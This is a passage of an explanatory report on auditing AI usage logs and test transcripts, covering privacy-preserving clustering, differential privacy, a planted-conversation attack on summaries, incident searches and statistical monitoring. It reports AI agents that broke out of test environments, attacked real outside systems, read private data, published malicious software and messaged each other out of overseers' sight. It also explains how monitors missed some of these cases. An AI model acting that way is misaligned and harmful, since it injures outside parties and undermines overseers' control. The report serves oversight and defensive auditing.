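The 40 could also end up in a larger cluster, perhaps with 2,960 people who have ordinary questions about phone and account settings. That cluster would pass the threshold, but the 40 would make up only 1.3% of it. If each user has one conversation and the naming model reads 50 summaries, as in Clio, there is about a 49% chance that those summaries include any from the 40, and a 3% chance that they include more than two. Clio instructs the model to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, so the cluster would probably be called something like "Help with phone and account settings", and lowering the threshold would not change that name.

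Sampling makes small groups even harder to see. If the audit covers a random tenth of users, a behaviour has to involve about 10,000 people across the service before 1,000 of them appear in the sample.

Filtering conversations before clustering them solves part of the problem. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and ran Clio only on those. In the example, a filter for any attempt to get into someone else's accounts might keep 500 conversations, including the 40. Those 40 would then be 8% of the total and could well form a visible cluster. The company still could not publish the cluster under the 1,000-user rule, but authorised staff could find it with the threshold switched off, which is how Anthropic runs Clio for safety work. A published study should at least report what share of conversations the threshold removed.

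The threshold also protects privacy less than it seems to. In Anthropic's example, users' frustration was "low" in 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations and "medium" in 29%, so anyone can work out that the remaining conversation was "high", even if the tool hides that count. Anthropic treats this as a breach only if it reveals something private about an identifiable person, group or organisation. Still, it plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially after outside testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Larger minimums will make such links less likely but will also hide more small clusters, including harmful ones.

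### Differential privacy

A minimum size limits which groups appear, but it guarantees nothing about what their descriptions reveal. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It requires that the results be almost as likely whether or not any one conversation is in the data. If $x$ and $x'$ are datasets that differ by one conversation, $M$ is the method of analysis and $E$ is any set of possible results, then

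$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If we ignore $\delta$, including your conversation can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 2.7 times as likely when it is 1, and 148 times as likely when it is 5.

The usual way to meet this condition is to add random noise to counts before publishing them. If the 40 users in the example had their own category, the company could publish a noisy count of them with $\varepsilon$ set to 1. About 97% of the time, the published number would fall between 37 and 43, but readers could not tell whether any particular person was among those counted. For a category chosen in advance, a noisy count reveals much more than a 1,000-user threshold does.

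The noise has to grow with how much one person can contribute. If the company counted conversations and one user could have up to 50, protecting that user completely would take 50 times as much noise. The average error would be about 50, which is larger than a count of 40.

Privacy is harder to protect in discovery than in counting, because the groups and their names also come from private text. Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to protect the whole process. It adds noise when choosing the cluster centres and again when counting the members of each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes the description from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversation.

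Liu and colleagues measured what this costs by checking how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries of the same public conversations:

| Privacy setting | $\varepsilon$ for clustering | $\varepsilon$ for keywords | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
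| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the "very low" setting to about 300 at the "high" setting. Even the "high" setting is not especially strict, since its total $\varepsilon$ is 5, including 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

A model that compared the two sets of summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but this means little because it rated both sets below 1.4 out of 5 on average. Well-written summaries also can't show topics that are missing. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics were lost, but small ones are the most likely, since noise and size limits affect them most. The keyword list may also lack a suitable word for a new kind of harm, and Urania could not describe the harm without one.

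Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so someone who returns to the same subject in 30 conversations gets much weaker protection. *SHIP* (2026) compares several methods with strict guarantees and identifies another limit of earlier work, which mostly reports each attribute separately. Such results might show that many conversations are in Portuguese and many are about loans, but not whether they are the same conversations.

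Google has since used Urania on real requests for generating and editing images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) claims that the summaries will not contain sensitive data even if the keywords do. But the mathematical guarantee only limits how much any one conversation can affect the summaries, so a sensitive detail that many conversations share could still appear.

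### Whether the summaries leak

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an attacker could extract private details from Clio's summaries by planting conversations in the data. The tests used a local copy of Clio, real chats from WildChat and 100 artificial medical conversations, one per test. The attacker knew a patient's age, sex and at least one symptom, and tried to learn the diagnosis. Kairouz also worked on Urania, the rival approach.

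With Claude models, 1,000 chats and one known symptom, the attack found the right diagnosis for 39 of the 100 patients. A model guessing from the known details alone got 22 right. In a more cautious version, the attacker answered only when the summary clearly matched, and named a diagnosis for 17 patients, all correctly. Larger datasets gave better protection. With five known symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for 26 patients in a dataset of 1,000 chats, but for only 2 in one of 100,000.

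Across four families of models, the privacy-rating model passed all 163 descriptions that had leaked a diagnosis and gave more than half of them the highest rating. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or addresses and that an age, a sex and an illness were each too general to identify anyone. But an attacker who already knew something about the patient could identify them from those details combined.

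Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. Outsiders learn the sampling period only after a study, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and get past human review. The victim's conversation also has to be in the sample, and the chance of that is 1 in 400 if a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

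In a privacy audit that Anthropic commissioned from Imperial College London, testers had two weeks with the published clusters and could not identify any user. They did not plant conversations, however, so the audit does not settle the matter. For now, the attack seems a small risk to any given user of a large, general service. The risk is greater in a study of a small population, such as the patients of one clinic, because the victim's conversation is much more likely to be included.

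Differential privacy reduced the leaks. With Urania's $\varepsilon$ at 25, only 48% of the cautious attacker's answers were correct when the system used Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. An $\varepsilon$ of 25 is far too high to guarantee much privacy, so the noise gave more protection in this test than the formal guarantee required.

### When to open individual transcripts

The case for reviewing only aggregates is strongest when the results will leave the company. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and most questions about how they use AI can be answered without anyone reading what they wrote. If staff can't read the conversations, they also won't be tempted to look up someone they know, and reviewers will see much less distressing material.

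A cluster description is a model's interpretation, so somebody has to be able to check it. Anthropic warns that ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Descriptions also can't establish intent. The people asking how to read a partner's messages might include a novelist and someone who fears that their partner is reading theirs. Closing all 40 accounts because of a label would be unfair, and Anthropic says it takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

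Even Clio's accuracy figure depends on people having read real conversations. They read 200 and estimated that Clio was 96% accurate, with a 95% interval of about 92% to 98%. In an archive of a million, 200 is one conversation in 5,000. Opening that many seems reasonable to check whether the summaries are right, particularly if a company intends to publish the results or act on them.

Rules can limit the intrusion on users' privacy. A reviewer who wants to check a worrying cluster could record the reason, then open 20 transcripts chosen at random, with the account names hidden and each access logged. A second person would have to confirm a serious violation before anyone could see whose account it was. If all 20 came from tenants asking what a clause in their lease meant, the reviewer would correct the cluster's label without learning who the tenants were.

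## Searching an archive for rare and serious events

Clustering usually hides a single serious case, so an auditor who needs to know whether something has ever happened has to search the whole archive. Anthropic searched its records this way in the summer of 2026, looking for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It published enough detail to show how such a search works and how it can go wrong.

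The records came from testing and training Anthropic's models, not from customer traffic. That made the search easier in some ways, because staff could read any transcript without intruding on a user. But customer logs present the same main difficulties: the archive is far too large to read, the cases are extremely rare, and nobody knows how many there are. An auditor of customer logs would mainly have to change the clue the scanner looks for. A web address is a useful clue in a test that should have no internet access, but ordinary chats are full of web addresses. A better clue in customer logs might be an agent using a password that nobody gave it.

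### Three searches and four incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

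The three incidents involved six runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs of one exercise, while Mythos 5's malicious package and the internal research model's break-in each occurred in one run. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything, so waiting for victims to complain would not have uncovered those cases.

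Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an agentic search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In such a search, an AI agent typically chooses its own queries, opens whatever looks promising and follows up leads. The search can produce results in a day, as it did here, but the agent doesn't check every transcript for the same things, so the auditor can't easily tell what it missed. A review "of 141,006 runs" may not mean that a model read every transcript in full.

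In August, while staff were assembling transcripts for METR's investigation, they noticed a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. A scan of these revealed a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model tried to abort the exercise, but a configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between those attempts, it found a machine that belonged to an outside party, used a password from a file there to gain administrator access, and read one person's private information.

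Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many evaluations unrelated to security. They also included records of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards) and logs of subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work.

| Search | Transcripts covered | Method | Result |
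|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | Agentic search | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | The missed set, size unpublished | Scan | One more incident, in one run |
| After the fourth incident | About 481 million | Two-stage scan | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

Anthropic had already found all four incidents before its largest scan, so the scan added only a search for a fifth. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* incorrectly reports that finding the incidents required that scan.

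### Why a gap in the inventory does the most damage

The July search found six of the seven runs that Anthropic now knows about. The seventh was in a set of transcripts that the search left out, so a better scanner would not have found it either.

If an archive contains 80% of the true cases and the scanners find 85% of those, the audit finds 68% of all true cases. Perfect scanners would raise that to 80%, while a complete archive would raise it to 85%. The auditor can measure how many cases a scanner misses by testing it, but no test within the archive will reveal that a whole set of records is missing.

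Missing records may also be riskier than the rest. Runs can be missing from the inventory because an outside company hosted them or because they used older software, and they may have gone unmonitored for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring of internal agents had left out evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but mostly it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. All four incidents happened in exercises built by one outside partner, the security company Irregular. A random 10% sample of transcripts would have had a 10% chance of including any particular single-run incident, and a 34% chance of including at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs.

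Staff found the gap by accident when they listed the transcripts again to prepare data for METR. An auditor can look for such gaps by asking a second person to build the inventory from a different source, such as computing bills.

The four incidents also exclude one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 481 million transcripts included those runs, which would have been another useful test of the scan.

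### The arithmetic of two stages

The first stage of the wide scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). A simple program can tell public IP addresses from internal ones, because internal networks normally use ranges that never appear on the public internet. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, that passed the first stage.

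At ten minutes each, people would need about 1.5 million hours to read 9.2 million transcripts, or a year's work for roughly 770 people. A model can read them all, but the first stage still saves a lot of money. If a review by Claude cost 10 cents per transcript, reviewing everything would cost about $48 million, while reviewing the 9.2 million would cost $920,000.

The saving comes at the price of some recall. If the first stage passes 95% of true cases and the second recognises 90% of the cases that reach it, the whole scan finds

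$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$$

or 85.5% of them. The 90% has to be measured on cases that got through the first stage. Those are probably the more obvious ones, so a figure from some other collection of cases could be wrong here. The safest approach is to run the same known cases through both stages and count how many come out at the end.

The first stage should therefore pass too much rather than too little, because later stages cannot recover a case that it drops. The seven known runs amount to fewer than one in a million of the transcripts that Anthropic's first stage passed, which is acceptable because a model did the next round of reading.

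An auditor should consider how the first stage could miss a real case because the transcript lacks the clue. For example, an agent's script might connect to an outside server without printing the server's address. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a software store on OpenAI's own network, so a scan for public addresses could have missed many of them. Searching for a second clue as well, such as an error message from a login page or a password in a command, would catch some of these cases but also send more harmless transcripts to the next stage.

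The second stage determines how much people have to read. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, reviewers would have 9,200 false alarms to read, or about 1,500 hours of work at ten minutes each. At 1%, they would have 92,000. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts its second stage flagged or how many of them people read. It also gives no recall for either stage, so outsiders can't calculate how much the scan would have missed.

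### Why 3 in 141,006 is not a failure rate

An estimate of the chance that Claude will break into a real system depends almost entirely on which counts the auditor uses, even though Claude's conduct is the same in each calculation. Dividing the three incidents by 141,006 gives about 1 in 47,000, while counting the six runs instead gives about 1 in 23,500. Dividing the seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts gives about 1 in 69 million.

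The denominators include many runs in which such an event was unlikely. Anthropic selected the 141,006 runs because Claude could have obtained internet access, but in many of them it may have solved the exercise without looking for that access. A useful failure rate would require the number of runs in which the internet was accessible and the model was stuck, which Anthropic hasn't published. Six bad runs would be 1% of the total if there were 600 such runs, but 10% if there were 60.

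Anthropic's later experiments suggest that the rate in such situations can be high. The company built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably too high to apply to real tests, because the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour and the models did serious harm only when they took some part of the situation to be fake. Even so, a figure of 1 in 47,000 would be a very misleading guide to what Mythos 5 was likely to do in that position.

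The numerator is limited too, because it includes only what the search found, and it was out of date within weeks. The six runs involved three different models, and four of the runs repeated the same flawed exercise, so they aren't six independent pieces of evidence about "Claude". The models had also been told to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The July figures are best reported as a count alongside the number of runs searched, as in "a search of 141,006 runs found three incidents".

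### Planting cases to measure what a search misses

Reading a random sample of rejected transcripts is impractical for a behaviour this rare, though it works well for common ones. Anthropic's first stage rejected about 472 million transcripts. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to read about 140 million of them, and find no cases, to show that fewer than ten of the 472 million were cases.

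The auditor can test the search by planting cases in the archive. Before the scan begins, someone outside the search team writes artificial incidents, or disguises real ones by changing the names and addresses, and mixes them into the archive. Neither the search team nor the reviewers know which cases are planted, so the test also covers the reviewers' judgement. The planted cases are recorded in a separate list so that they can be excluded from the final count.

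Suppose the search finds 54 of 60 planted cases. Its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 95%. If it also found nine real cases, the best estimate would be ten in all, with one missed. Recording which stage dropped each missed case shows what to fix. If the first stage dropped five of the six missed planted cases, improving the prompt for the second would help little.

Easy planted cases overstate how well the search works. The set should include some cases in which the important evidence is spread over hundreds of steps, some in which the script never prints the address it contacts, and some in which the model's output contains emphatic claims that everything is simulated. Such claims led Anthropic's offline monitor to miss the Mythos 5 incident in its back-test.

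However, people can only plant cases they can imagine. Before July, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so it probably would not have planted such a case in an archive either.

Planted transcripts also don't test whether every record reached the archive. To check that, auditors need to run tests at the source, including at each outside partner.

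### Comparing two independent searches

Another way to estimate the number of missed cases is to search the archive twice and see how much the results overlap. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and check what share is marked.

Suppose search A finds 12 confirmed cases and search B finds 15, with 9 in common. Search A found 9 of B's 15 cases, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all the cases in the archive, its 12 must come from a total of 20. In general, with $a$ and $b$ for the numbers that each search found and $m$ for the number in common,

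$$N = \frac{a \times b}{m} = \frac{12 \times 15}{9} = 20$$

| | Found by B | Missed by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Missed by A | 6 | 2 (estimated) | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Together, the searches found 18 different cases, which leaves about 2 that neither found. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. The upper end of a standard 95% interval is about 23 cases, so 5 could be unseen. The estimate also depends heavily on the overlap. If the searches had only 6 cases in common, it would be 30 cases, with 9 unseen.

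The method assumes that the second search is as likely to find a case the first search missed as one it found. Two searches of the same archive rarely meet that condition. Suppose the archive holds 40 cases, but only 20 of their transcripts contain a web address. If both searches start by looking for web addresses, they could still find 12 and 15 cases, with 9 in common, and the formula would still give 20. The auditor would report 2 unseen cases when there were 22. Shared blind spots always lower the estimate, which makes the searches look more complete.

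(The opposite error is possible too. If one search specialises in stolen passwords and the other in malicious software, they will have few cases in common and the formula will give too high a total.)

Two searches are probably not independent just because they use different models, or different prompts for the same model, since the same misleading statement in a transcript may mislead both. It is better for each search to use different evidence. One team could search the transcripts with the chain of thought removed while another searches network records without seeing any transcripts. Reports from outside the company are also useful, although they would have added little to Anthropic's July search.

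### How much the wide scan confirms

Anthropic's earlier searches had found four incidents, and the wide scan found the same four. The formula therefore gives an estimated total of 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4 incidents, which would mean the searches missed none. But the formula assumes that the searches were independent, and there are several reasons to doubt that they were.

Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it ran the wide scan, and it doesn't say whether it avoided using them to build the scan. It would have been natural to check that the scan caught them and adjust it if it didn't. If Anthropic did so, finding them again shows only that the adjustment worked. Even if it didn't use them, four cases are too few to show that the scan's recall is high.

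The searches probably also shared blind spots. All of them looked for internet access, and Claude read the transcripts in the second stage of the wide scan. If Claude accepted another model's claim that a real company was part of a simulation, it would have cleared the transcript. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude could see the chain of thought at that stage.

The overlap also covers only records that Anthropic searched twice. The July search covered 141,006 transcripts, or 0.03% of 481 million, and the August set was probably small by comparison. Almost all of the wide archive therefore seems to have been searched only once, and the overlap cannot show what that search missed.

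The scan showed that the method could find incidents like the four in an enormous archive, and it found no others. A fifth incident that closely resembled them, with a model in a security exercise openly attacking an outside address, now seems unlikely in the records that Anthropic searched. The scan is much weaker evidence against an attack that left no address in the transcript, or one that Claude would have excused. Less serious cases may also exist, because Anthropic's statement rules out only others of "similar or worse severity".

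Outsiders would learn more from repeating the scan with 60 varied cases planted in the archive than from scanning another hundred million transcripts. They would also learn more from a second search by people who had never seen the four incidents, using another company's model.

### OpenAI's unconnected warnings

Anthropic's July search missed an incident because nobody had looked at the right transcripts. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, saw the warning signs but didn't connect them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May, more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.

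| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message board and had reached the internet | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | Agents were probing the research network from a security evaluation | The on-call team advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | Someone had gained administrator control of the software store | Staff rebuilt the store, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
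| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of the software store's accounts | Staff began stopping the evaluation and investigating |

The companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing details. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after its own break-in, and had come across the name of OpenAI's software store while investigating.

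OpenAI could have made the same kind of comparison internally much earlier, because the events in May, June and early July all involved the software store. A shared register of findings would help. Each entry would list the systems, accounts, passwords and evaluation runs involved, and anyone adding an entry would see any earlier entries that matched. The team that opened the incident on 5 July would then have found the message board reported in May and June. Someone would still have needed to recognise that agents in supposedly separate tests were working together, and needed the authority to keep the evaluation switched off.

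The pattern is easier to see in a table than it was at the time. OpenAI hasn't said how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks, so it is hard to judge how much these stood out. The company seems slightly undecided about whether it should have responded sooner. Its blog post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report, published the same day, says they "could have". METR's outside review doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI set the review's scope to start on 26 June, after the May sighting.

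Low precision makes this sort of failure more likely, since reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms learn to expect another. Anthropic found a milder version of the problem in its training programme, where reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. An auditor can have a second person recheck a sample of dismissed flags, and can reopen old dismissals whenever a similar case is confirmed. OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe alerts, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

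Auditors can also use each confirmed incident to decide where to look next. After July, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its monitors' recall for this behaviour, then ran them over old training records. The results showed that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

The investigation also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the July message board were among the 198 tasks, out of 898 in the evaluation, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Three of the four Claude incidents began after the model had failed to reach or break into its assigned target. An auditor with limited time could therefore start with long runs on tasks that no model has solved, or whose target went offline partway through. The rest of the archive still needs a scan, because Mythos 5 decided to publish malicious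 software while its target was working.

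## Detecting slow change and patterns spread across accounts

Searching for serious incidents works when a single transcript shows what went wrong, but some misconduct is spread across so many conversations that each transcript looks ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps. In two weeks they chatted with at least 25,000 real users, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. The instructions in each conversation looked like those of a normal role-play app, so a scanner checking one conversation at a time would have found almost nothing to flag.

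Gradual change is just as hard to see in single transcripts. If a behaviour becomes 10% more common over a few months, each new case still looks like the old ones. Auditors look for both kinds of pattern with batch analysis, the statistical analysis of many records together, by account, group or period.

### Pooling weak evidence

Suppose a scanner flags 1% of ordinary requests, and one account has 4 flags in 200 requests, twice the expected number. An ordinary account of this size would get four or more flags by chance about one time in seven, so if a service had 100,000 such accounts, about 14,000 of them would have at least four flags.

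A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. If the auditor investigated only accounts with 11 or more flags, about one innocent account in the 100,000 would qualify. But an account with a true flag rate of 2% would reach 11 flags only about 0.3% of the time.

Now suppose that 50 such accounts belong to one operator. Together they have 200 flags in 10,000 requests, where the auditor expects 100. For $n$ requests with a flag rate of $f$, the standard deviation of the count is

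$$\sqrt{nf(1-f)}$$

which here is about 10. The group is therefore ten standard deviations above the baseline, which chance would practically never produce. The excess grows in proportion to the number of accounts, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. One account is 1.4 standard deviations out, ten are 4.5 and fifty are 10.

The formula exaggerates the evidence because it treats every request as independent. Innocent accounts differ in how often they are flagged, and a crime novelist may set off the scanner every day. If ordinary accounts' flag rates varied by a standard deviation of one percentage point, the standard deviation for 50 accounts would be about 17 flags, and the group would be about six standard deviations from the expected total. That is still convincing, but the evidence from a group of five accounts would no longer be. The auditor can measure this variation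 by drawing many random groups of 50 unconnected accounts and seeing how much their totals differ.

### Linking accounts, and what wrong links do

The auditor needs a reason to believe that accounts belong together. Common reasons are shared payment methods, network addresses and sign-up details, requests that rise and fall at the same times, and nearly identical prompts. All of these can mislead. A university may put thousands of people behind one network address, and people who copied a prompt from the same tutorial will send nearly identical text.

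Missed links and false links both weaken the evidence. If the auditor connects only 5 of the 50 accounts, there are 20 flags where 10 are expected, an excess of about three standard deviations. If the 50 accounts share a proxy service with 950 ordinary ones and the auditor treats all 1,000 as one group, there are 2,100 flags where 2,000 are expected. The excess falls to about 2.2 standard deviations, and the auditor puts 950 innocent customers under suspicion. False links also tend to spread, because a single wrong link between two large groups merges them.

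The most tempting mistake is to choose accounts by their flags and then test those same flags. If an auditor picks 50 innocent accounts because each has at least 4 flags, they will have about 226 flags in total, more than the real operation had. The auditor has to link the accounts through other evidence, such as payments or network addresses, before adding up their flags.

Even a correct link may not identify who wrote a request. Anthropic investigated an account that had drafted a grant application for research on poxviruses, and found that a reseller was using it to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese lab Moonshot AI of secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude. An auditor who correctly traced such an account to Moonshot could still wrongly hold Moonshot's staff responsible for what the customers asked.

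Linking accounts matters for enforcement because closing them one at a time often achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The company now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. This is sensible, but it makes a wrong link more harmful, so closing an account should also require some evidence about that account.

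### How many transcripts a small change takes

Suppose long experience has shown that a behaviour appears in 1 of every 10,000 transcripts, and the auditor wants to know whether it has risen to 1.5. The usual standard is a test with a 5% chance of reporting a rise when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With $p_0$ for the old rate and $p_1$ for the new one, the number of transcripts needed for a rare behaviour is roughly

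$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

which comes to about 290,000. In that many transcripts, the auditor would expect 29 cases at the old rate and about 44 at the new one. Smaller changes take far more:

| Rise from 1 per 10,000 to | Transcripts needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80,000 |
| 1.5 | 290,000 |
| 1.1 | 6.4 million |

These figures are probably too low. Auditors rarely know the old rate exactly, and if they estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, detecting the rise to 1.5 takes about 620,000 transcripts from each period. The figures also assume correct labels. A scanner might catch every case but wrongly flag 10 clean transcripts in every 10,000. If nobody reads the flags to remove the false ones, the same rise moves the flag rate only from 11 to 11.5 per 10,000, and the auditor needs about 2.8 million transcripts.

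### Cumulative-sum charts

That calculation suits a single comparison between two periods. An auditor who watches a daily count needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, and the simplest is to raise one when a day's count is unusually high. Suppose a service normally has 100 flags a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, or 130 flags. If the true mean rises to 110, the count will exceed 130 only about once every 44 days. Because the rule judges each day alone, it doesn't combine the evidence from weeks of slightly high counts.

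A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. With $x(t)$ for the count on day $t$, it keeps a running total

$$S(t) = \max(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - k)$$

and raises the alarm when the total passes a limit. Here $k$ is 105 and the limit is 50. On a normal day, the count is about 5 below $k$, so the total stays near zero. Once the level rises to 110, the total grows by about 5 a day. The zero in the formula stops quiet months from building up a credit that would delay a later alarm.

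| Day after the rise | Flags | Flags minus 105 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | +7 | 7 |
| 2 | 104 | −1 | 6 |
| 3 | 118 | +13 | 19 |
| 4 | 103 | −2 | 17 |
| 5 | 114 | +9 | 26 |
| 6 | 109 | +4 | 30 |
| 7 | 98 | −7 | 23 |
| 8 | 121 | +16 | 39 |
| 9 | 107 | +2 | 41 |
| 10 | 116 | +11 | 52 |

The alarm goes off on day 10, although no day came near 130.

The best value of $k$ is halfway between the normal level and the level that the auditor wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university course slides, explains that no other chart with equally rare false alarms detects that particular rise faster on average. For other rises the advantage varies:

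| True level rises to | CUSUM: average days to alarm | Limit at 130: average days to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 38 | 161 |
| 110 | 10 | 44 |
| 120 | 4 | 6 |
| 130 | 2.6 | 2 |

The simple limit is slightly faster for a large jump, so it makes sense to run both.

The CUSUM detects change sooner without raising more false alarms. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide by a maker of statistics software, gives one false alarm in about 370 observations for a three-standard-deviation limit that covers both rises and falls. A two-sided CUSUM has the same rate when its limit is 4.77 standard deviations, according to another of SigmaXL's worked examples. A chart that covers only rises has half as many false alarms, or about one in 740 days. Raising the CUSUM's limit to 5 standard deviations, as in the example, reduces this to about one in 930 days.

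All these figures depend on knowing the normal level and its variation. If the normal level is really 102, false alarms come about every 200 days. If weekends and holidays, for example, raise the standard deviation to 15, false alarms come about every 70 days. Before relying on a chart, the auditor should run it over several past months with no known changes.

JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a software manual, recommends the method for gradual drift as well as sudden shifts. The chart can still miss drift if the baseline moves with it. If the count rises by one flag a week and the auditor compares each day with the average of the previous 30 days, the count stays only about 2 above its baseline, within the allowance of 5, even though it rises by 52 over a year. With the baseline fixed at 100, the chart would normally raise the alarm within about two months.

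### Many tests and constant checking

An auditor who tests 1,000 groups of accounts at the 5% level will get about 50 false alarms if nothing is wrong with any of them. The strict remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but with 1,000 tests this hides all but the strongest signals.

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less strict method in 1995 that limits the share of false alarms among the results the auditor reports. The auditor starts with each test's p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed, and sorts these from smallest to largest. With $m$ tests and a target of 10%, the threshold for the $i$-th smallest p-value is $0.10 \times i/m$. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its threshold, then reports that result and all those with smaller p-values.

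Suppose a company checks 20 products for a rise in some behaviour, and these are the six smallest p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Meets its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.044 | 0.030 | No |

The other fourteen are all above 0.10. Because the fourth product meets its threshold, the auditor reports the first four, including the third. An ordinary 5% test would have reported six, and the strict method only one. If the tests are independent, or tend to err in the same direction, then on average no more than 10% of the reported changes will be false. That rate is good for leads to investigate but too high for closing accounts automatically.

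Repeated checking causes the same problem over time, as when someone looks at a dashboard every morning and acts on the first "significant" result. If an auditor applies a conventional 5% test ten times as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With a hundred checks, it is about 37%.

Some tests stay valid however often the auditor checks the results. To detect the rise from 1 to 1.5 cases per 10,000 transcripts, the auditor can track a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two rates explain the data so far. The auditor starts the ratio at 1, then multiplies it by 1.5 for every case found and by 0.61 for every 10,000 transcripts read. If the rate is still 1 per 10,000, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. After 100,000 transcripts, 10 cases would give a ratio of 0.4, while 20 cases would give a ratio of 22 and justify an alarm.

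If the true rate is 1.5, this test needs about 300,000 transcripts on average, much the same as the fixed test. It detects a rise to 3 after roughly 45,000, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for a sample size chosen in advance. But the score includes every transcript since the start, so after a year without change it is tiny and may take months to recover when the rate rises. The CUSUM avoids this by starting again from zero, but it raises a false alarm every few years. It is therefore better for permanent monitoring, while the score is better for questions with a natural starting point, such as whether a group of accounts has misbehaved since signing up.

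### How much can hide in the noise

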